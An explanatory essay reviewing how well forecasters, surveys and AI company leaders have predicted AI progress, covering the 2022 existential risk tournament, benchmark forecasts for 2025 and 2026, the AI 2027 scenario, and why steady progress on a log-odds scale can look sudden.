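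### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of those founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1985 the most successful commercial AI programs followed hand-written rules to do narrow jobs, such as checking orders for computer parts. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

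People repeat these predictions because they were so wrong, which makes them a poor guide to what most researchers believed. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey, the median estimate was that human-level AI was about fifty years away.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a broader sample of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is close enough to interest people but far enough away that few will remember to check. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and amateurs gave similar dates, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her.

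Several recent forecasts also give dates 15 to 25 years away. In December 2024 AI Impacts' respondents put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 18 years away, and in 2026 the LEAP panel's superforecasters put AGI 21 years away and its experts 24. That is a reason for some suspicion, but if AGI ever arrives, "in 20 years" will have been the right answer 20 years earlier. AI Impacts' respondents also haven't always given such dates, since in 2016 they said 45 years.

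### What the tournament of 2022 got wrong

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Its organisers have now scored 38 of its 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the scored questions were about AI's performance on hard tests. The table shows the chance each group gave to the result that occurred.

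| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, when it solved five of the olympiad's six problems.

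A good forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to an event that then happens, so one surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but four are stronger evidence. The four results were clearly related, because the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. Had they been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of getting all of them. Even for related events, the chance that all of them happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so the chance of all four results was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'.

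The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or figures that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but no better than extending the trend.

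### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the year-end results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
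| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |

These errors go in both directions, and the FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that the same respondents expected AI companies to earn only about half of what the companies actually earned.

Several of the LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026 have already proved too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed.

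| Question | Forecast for end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% (LEAP experts) | At least 33% |
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Longest 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts), 3.5 hours (LEAP superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $105 billion by August |

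The LiveCodeBench result is less dramatic than it seems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the top four models had together solved three.

Todd uses these and other results to argue that almost everyone underestimated the previous 18 months. He also grades his own five formal LEAP forecasts. Three were inside the ranges he had given, and the other two were much too low. His FrontierMath forecast was higher than most other panellists', but he did not expect 97% until 2030. Todd chose which questions to discuss, and they lean towards mathematics, programming and revenue, where growth has been fastest, so his comparison can't show how well people forecast AI in general.

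Most of his figures agree with the original sources, but some need care. He gives the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 as 53% instead of 33%. If both figures come from sets of 15 problems, they differ by three problems. The LEAP forecast was far too low either way. He also writes that AI had reached most people's forecast for the 80% time horizon by April. METR's measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes, published on 8 May, passed the public's median of 3 hours but not the slightly higher medians of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters. The experts' and superforecasters' medians will almost certainly turn out to be too low, but that measurement alone did not show that they were.

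OpenAI and Anthropic underestimated their own revenue too. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts their combined annualized revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had reportedly budgeted for roughly 2.2-fold growth over the year and Anthropic for fourfold growth at most. OpenAI started the year at about $20 billion and Anthropic at about $10 billion, so those plans implied a combined total of no more than about $84 billion by December.

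Traders in a betting market also underestimated the final rise in scores on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest problems. In May 2026, the few dozen traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, who bet play money, gave a 4% chance that any system would reach 90% by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. Epoch AI's corrections in June probably also made 90% easier to reach, since no model can earn the point for a problem whose official answer is wrong.

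### The AI Impacts milestones

Researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked these estimates after the release of ChatGPT and found that, taken together, they looked about right. By then AI could write school essays, but it still couldn't fold laundry or master the video game *Angry Birds*. Judging the estimates together can hide large errors, because tasks AI managed earlier than predicted offset those it managed later.

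The largest apparent error is in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous unsolved problem until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow. Independent mathematicians have not yet validated the result, and Todd warns that validation could take several years. If they confirm it, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

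OpenAI has also claimed solutions to hundreds of less famous problems. Even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails, one of those might count as a long-standing unsolved problem, so the survey's predicted date could still be decades too late.

Other forecasters were also surprised, though some less so. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help someone else solve one. They gave this a better than even chance only by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected AI's performance to differ more between problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and work that requires an original idea.

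### How fast reality followed *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario made enough dated predictions for its authors to compare actual progress with its schedule. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the pace of progress on each prediction for 2025, where 100% means exactly on schedule, and found an overall pace of about 65%. At that pace, what the scenario describes as one year of progress takes about 18 months. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was 75%, or 16 months.

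The overall figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, about four months later than predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at first and far ahead by September 2026. Todd points out that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year at that point, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

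The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within each category, such as benchmarks or revenue, and then averaged the categories. When they averaged all the 2025 predictions directly, the pace was 75% rather than 65%. They considered the direct average a worse measure and published their spreadsheet so that others could check the calculation.

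A pace below 100% is also to be expected, because the scenario's dates were earlier than its authors' median forecasts. The authors' forecasts were moderately too fast, whereas those from most panels and surveys were too slow.

### Company leaders' missed dates

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records well-known public predictions. Of the five settled by September 2026, only Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet against Paul Christiano that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025 had come true. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

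Musk's prediction was wrong by any ordinary standard, but Altman's is harder to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the claim that AI would work more like an employee in 2025 "fairly accurate," at least in programming, where people could give an agent a substantial change to make and leave it to work. The Ledger, which relies partly on AI models to check its verdicts, marked a very similar claim as a miss.

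In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. This shows that his advice was bad, but the figures don't measure how well the software read scans.

One in five is a low success rate, but the Ledger's predictions aren't typical. It collects the most attention-grabbing ones, and those with early dates come due first. A prediction of AGI by 2025 has already proved wrong, while a wrong prediction for 2060 may look sensible for decades. Todd's rule of thumb is more favorable to the leaders. He found that events they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

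### What forecasters got right

Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue "pretty much as normal for a while". These forecasts deserve less credit than a correct forecast of a large change would, because anyone who always predicts no change would also have been right. Still, someone who had underestimated AI's test scores, then learned the true scores and used them to forecast economic effects, could easily have predicted far too much disruption.

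Some more specific predictions also held up. The scenario *AI 2027* described computer-using assistants in mid-2025 that could order food or check a budget but struggled to gain many users. ChatGPT's agent, released that July, fitted this description well. *AI 2027* also predicted that specialised coding agents would change programmers' work while the public paid little attention. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year.

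Open Philanthropy's review of an older set of Metaculus forecasts found that users had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, in the number of papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures.

### Why steady progress looks slow and then sudden

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index implies that the same improvement in a model can raise its benchmark score by different amounts, depending on the starting score. A better scale uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves 2% of problems has odds of 2/98, or about 0.02. At 4%, its odds are 4/96, or about 0.04, roughly double. A rise from 33% to 50% also roughly doubles the odds, from about 0.5 to 1. The two rises are therefore about equally large improvements, even though the first adds 2 points to the score and the second adds 17.

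Suppose a model starts at 2% and its odds double every four months.

| Time | Odds | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 49 | 2% | – |
| After one year | 8 to 49 | 14% | 12 points |
| After two years | 64 to 49 | 57% | 43 points |
| After three years | 512 to 49 | 91% | 34 points |

Someone who saw only the first year and expected another 12 points would forecast 26% for the end of the second year. The score would be more than twice that, although progress had not sped up.

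Statisticians usually take the logarithm of the odds, so that each doubling of the odds is a step of the same size and steady progress is a straight line. Todd writes that he did not fully appreciate this when he made his early forecasts, and treated a rise from 2% to 4% as similar to one from 10% to 12%. He now compares the first rise to one from 10% to 20%, which is close, since doubling the odds takes 10% to 18%.

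Researchers made a similar mistake with ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, which led many people to expect that real progress would take years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76%. The odds of solving a puzzle doubled almost six times between 5% and 76%. They would also have doubled almost six times between 0.1% and 5%, and a small test can't distinguish a true success rate of 0.1% from zero. Models may therefore have improved a great deal while their scores barely moved.

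The scale explains only part of the surprise. On ARC-AGI, the second set of doublings took months instead of years. FrontierMath is a clearer case because there are more scores to compare. The best score rose from about 10% in January 2025 to about 41% at the end of the year. Extending that rise to September 2026 gives about 61% in a straight line and about 70% on the odds scale, but the actual score was 94%. The corrected problems could account for some of the remaining difference, but progress probably also sped up.

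### Choosing between an old trend and a new one

In early 2025, nobody could be sure whether the previous year's faster progress would last. Todd says he often chose forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, and that they were too low because the faster trend continued.

This compromise can produce large errors in forecasts of METR's time horizons. A one-hour horizon would grow to 11.5 hours in two years if it doubled at the pace since 2019, and to 295 hours at the faster pace since 2024. A forecaster who expects the number of doublings to be halfway between the two will predict about 58 hours, which will be wrong by a factor of about five if either trend holds.

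A forecaster who thinks two outcomes equally likely can reasonably predict something in between, because that reduces the worst possible error. But everyone who does this will be wrong in the same direction, which makes the errors look like a shared bias.

By spring 2026 there was much more evidence for the new trend, but the LEAP panel still forecast something close to the old one. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which would require doubling about every seven months, the average pace since 2019. Doubling every four months would give about 6.4 hours.

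Their longer forecast implied a far greater slowdown. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. Getting there from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 takes one and a quarter doublings, so each doubling would have to take between two and a half and just over three years. These are median answers to two separate questions, and some panellists may have thought about them quite differently. Still, few people would defend so sharp a slowdown if shown the calculation. The superforecasters gave 2028, which implies a smaller slowdown.

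Extending the most recent trend is also unreliable. Forecasters who did this in 2021 would have missed the jump in mathematics scores that surprised Hypermind's contestants, and a trend based on a few months of data may be mostly noise.

### Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast

AI researchers know which methods are promising and which problems remain unsolved. But to forecast well, they also have to judge how fast companies will spend money, how governments will respond and how confident to be in their predictions. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack these other skills. Few of them practice forecasting regularly, because researchers seldom have to score their informal predictions.

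Superforecasters know how to weigh evidence and express uncertainty, but in the 2022 tournament they gave the AI results that later occurred less than half the probability that experts did. Their general forecasting skill was not enough without the knowledge that language models were about to improve.

The best evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from forecasts over much shorter periods than the 21 years until the LEAP superforecasters' AGI date. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

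AI systems may soon make better short-term forecasts than people. One won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026. Developers can also have such a system forecast a past event using only the information available beforehand, then change the method and try again, which no person can do. This provides a lot of practice material on elections or company results, but none on AGI, because there is no past arrival to test against.

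### From a test score to a day's work

A forecaster can predict a benchmark result correctly and still misjudge its consequences. Olympiad problems, like METR's tasks, are far tidier than most office work. Someone who had known in 2021 that AI would win olympiad gold in 2025 might still reasonably have expected many white-collar jobs to disappear soon afterwards, because olympiad problems are also much harder than most office work.

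Hinton's forecast about radiologists is an older example. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, perform some procedures and take responsibility for mistakes. Hospitals may also order more scans when each one costs less to read. To predict radiologists' employment, Hinton would have needed to forecast all of this as well as the software's accuracy.

Forecasts can also err in the other direction. Companies may buy an AI that makes many mistakes if it saves enough time on the work it gets right. That could be why revenue grew faster than almost anyone predicted while national statistics barely changed. AGI forecasts face both difficulties because definitions of AGI usually refer to whole occupations, and most of the available data come from tests.

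### Forecasting something that has never happened

AGI is hard to forecast partly because it has never been built, so forecasters have no past cases from which to estimate how often research like this succeeds or how long it takes. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate how many houses will burn down next year because thousands burned down in previous years.

Forecasters can try to use the time that has already passed. A rule associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that, if an event has failed to occur in n years, the chance that it occurs in the next m years is:

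m / (n + 1 + m)

AI research became a field in 1956. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a 10/81, or 12%, chance that it arrives within the next ten years. But someone could argue that the years before modern deep learning are weak evidence, and start counting in 2012. With only 14 years without AGI, the chance rises to 10/25, or 40%. Both are valid uses of the rule, and the answer depends mainly on when one thinks serious work on AGI began.

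Forecasting is also hard because definitions can change before a forecast comes due. The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. LEAP's panellists forecast when most of them will agree that a system meets LEAP's definition. Both questions will have a clear answer, but it depends on people whose standards may become stricter as they get used to better AI, or looser after they hear companies use the word.

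### When companies and governments slow AI down

Many forecasts assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI development. AI Impacts asks its respondents to assume no major disruption to science, and the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. But in October 2026 OpenAI said it would stop training its most capable models on the live internet because of "significant risks" (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell how much this will slow OpenAI, because it may find other ways to train the same skills.

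A pause in AI training might delay AGI by less than the length of the pause. Suppose compute and better algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, and all developers stop training for a year while chip factories and data centres keep running. When training starts again, developers can use the chips built in the meantime to quickly make up the progress that more compute would have brought. They have still lost a year's work on algorithms, so the delay is closer to six months. If governments also limited the supply of chips, the delay could be a year or more.

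A six-month delay could easily push an event from late 2027 into 2028 and make a forecast of 2027 wrong. It would hardly matter to the LEAP experts' forecast, whose 25% and 75% points are 26 years apart.

If governments halt large training runs in spring 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears that year, the AI Futures Project's forecast will be impossible to score. The forecasters can fairly say that their assumption failed, and critics can reply that such a system would not have appeared anyway.

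AI forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can also affect the outcome they predict. The signatories of the September 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion want governments to prepare ways of slowing automated research. If a government acts because it believes an early date for AGI, its actions may make that date wrong. An early date can also persuade investors to pay for more data centres, which would bring AGI closer.

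### Do forecasters have any special knowledge?

In 2024, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that forecasters have no special knowledge of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Much of their argument also applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In their view, a government should act on a probability only if the forecaster can justify it, for example by counting similar past events, as insurers do, or by using a well-tested theory, as astronomers do to predict an eclipse. Forecasters of advanced AI can do neither, so their probabilities are personal judgements that look more exact than they are.

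A good record on other questions may not help much. The 2022 tournament's organisers compared each person's accuracy on the short-term questions with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates, so a government could not find the right number by asking the people with the best records.

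Forecasters can reply that governments and companies have to act on some view of the date anyway. A ministry that plans a ten-year training programme for translators is assuming that AI won't replace them within ten years. Stating a probability makes that assumption visible, so other people can criticise it and later check it. The alternative is often a vague claim that AGI is "close" or "far off", which nobody can prove wrong.

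They can also point out that some people do forecast better than others on questions whose answers are later known. Participants in the tournament were much more accurate than the public, and their combined forecasts were better still. LEAP's organisers hope to identify the panellists who do best on nearer questions, such as programming scores, and then see what those people expect in the longer term. Murphy and colleagues say the aim is to replace bold claims with precise forecasts that events can prove false. Narayanan is one of their co-authors, so he evidently doesn't object to forecasting itself.

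The objection is strongest against forecasts that give a single distant date. There is no evidence in the record that anyone can tell whether AGI will arrive in 2040 or 2055. The objection is weaker against forecasts for the next year or two, which people can base on measured trends and correct when they turn out wrong. It has intermediate force against forecasts of AGI around 2030, because forecasters can use the trends but also have to guess what capability would be enough.

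One of the tournament's AGI questions will be resolved in 2030. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by then, and the experts gave 9%.
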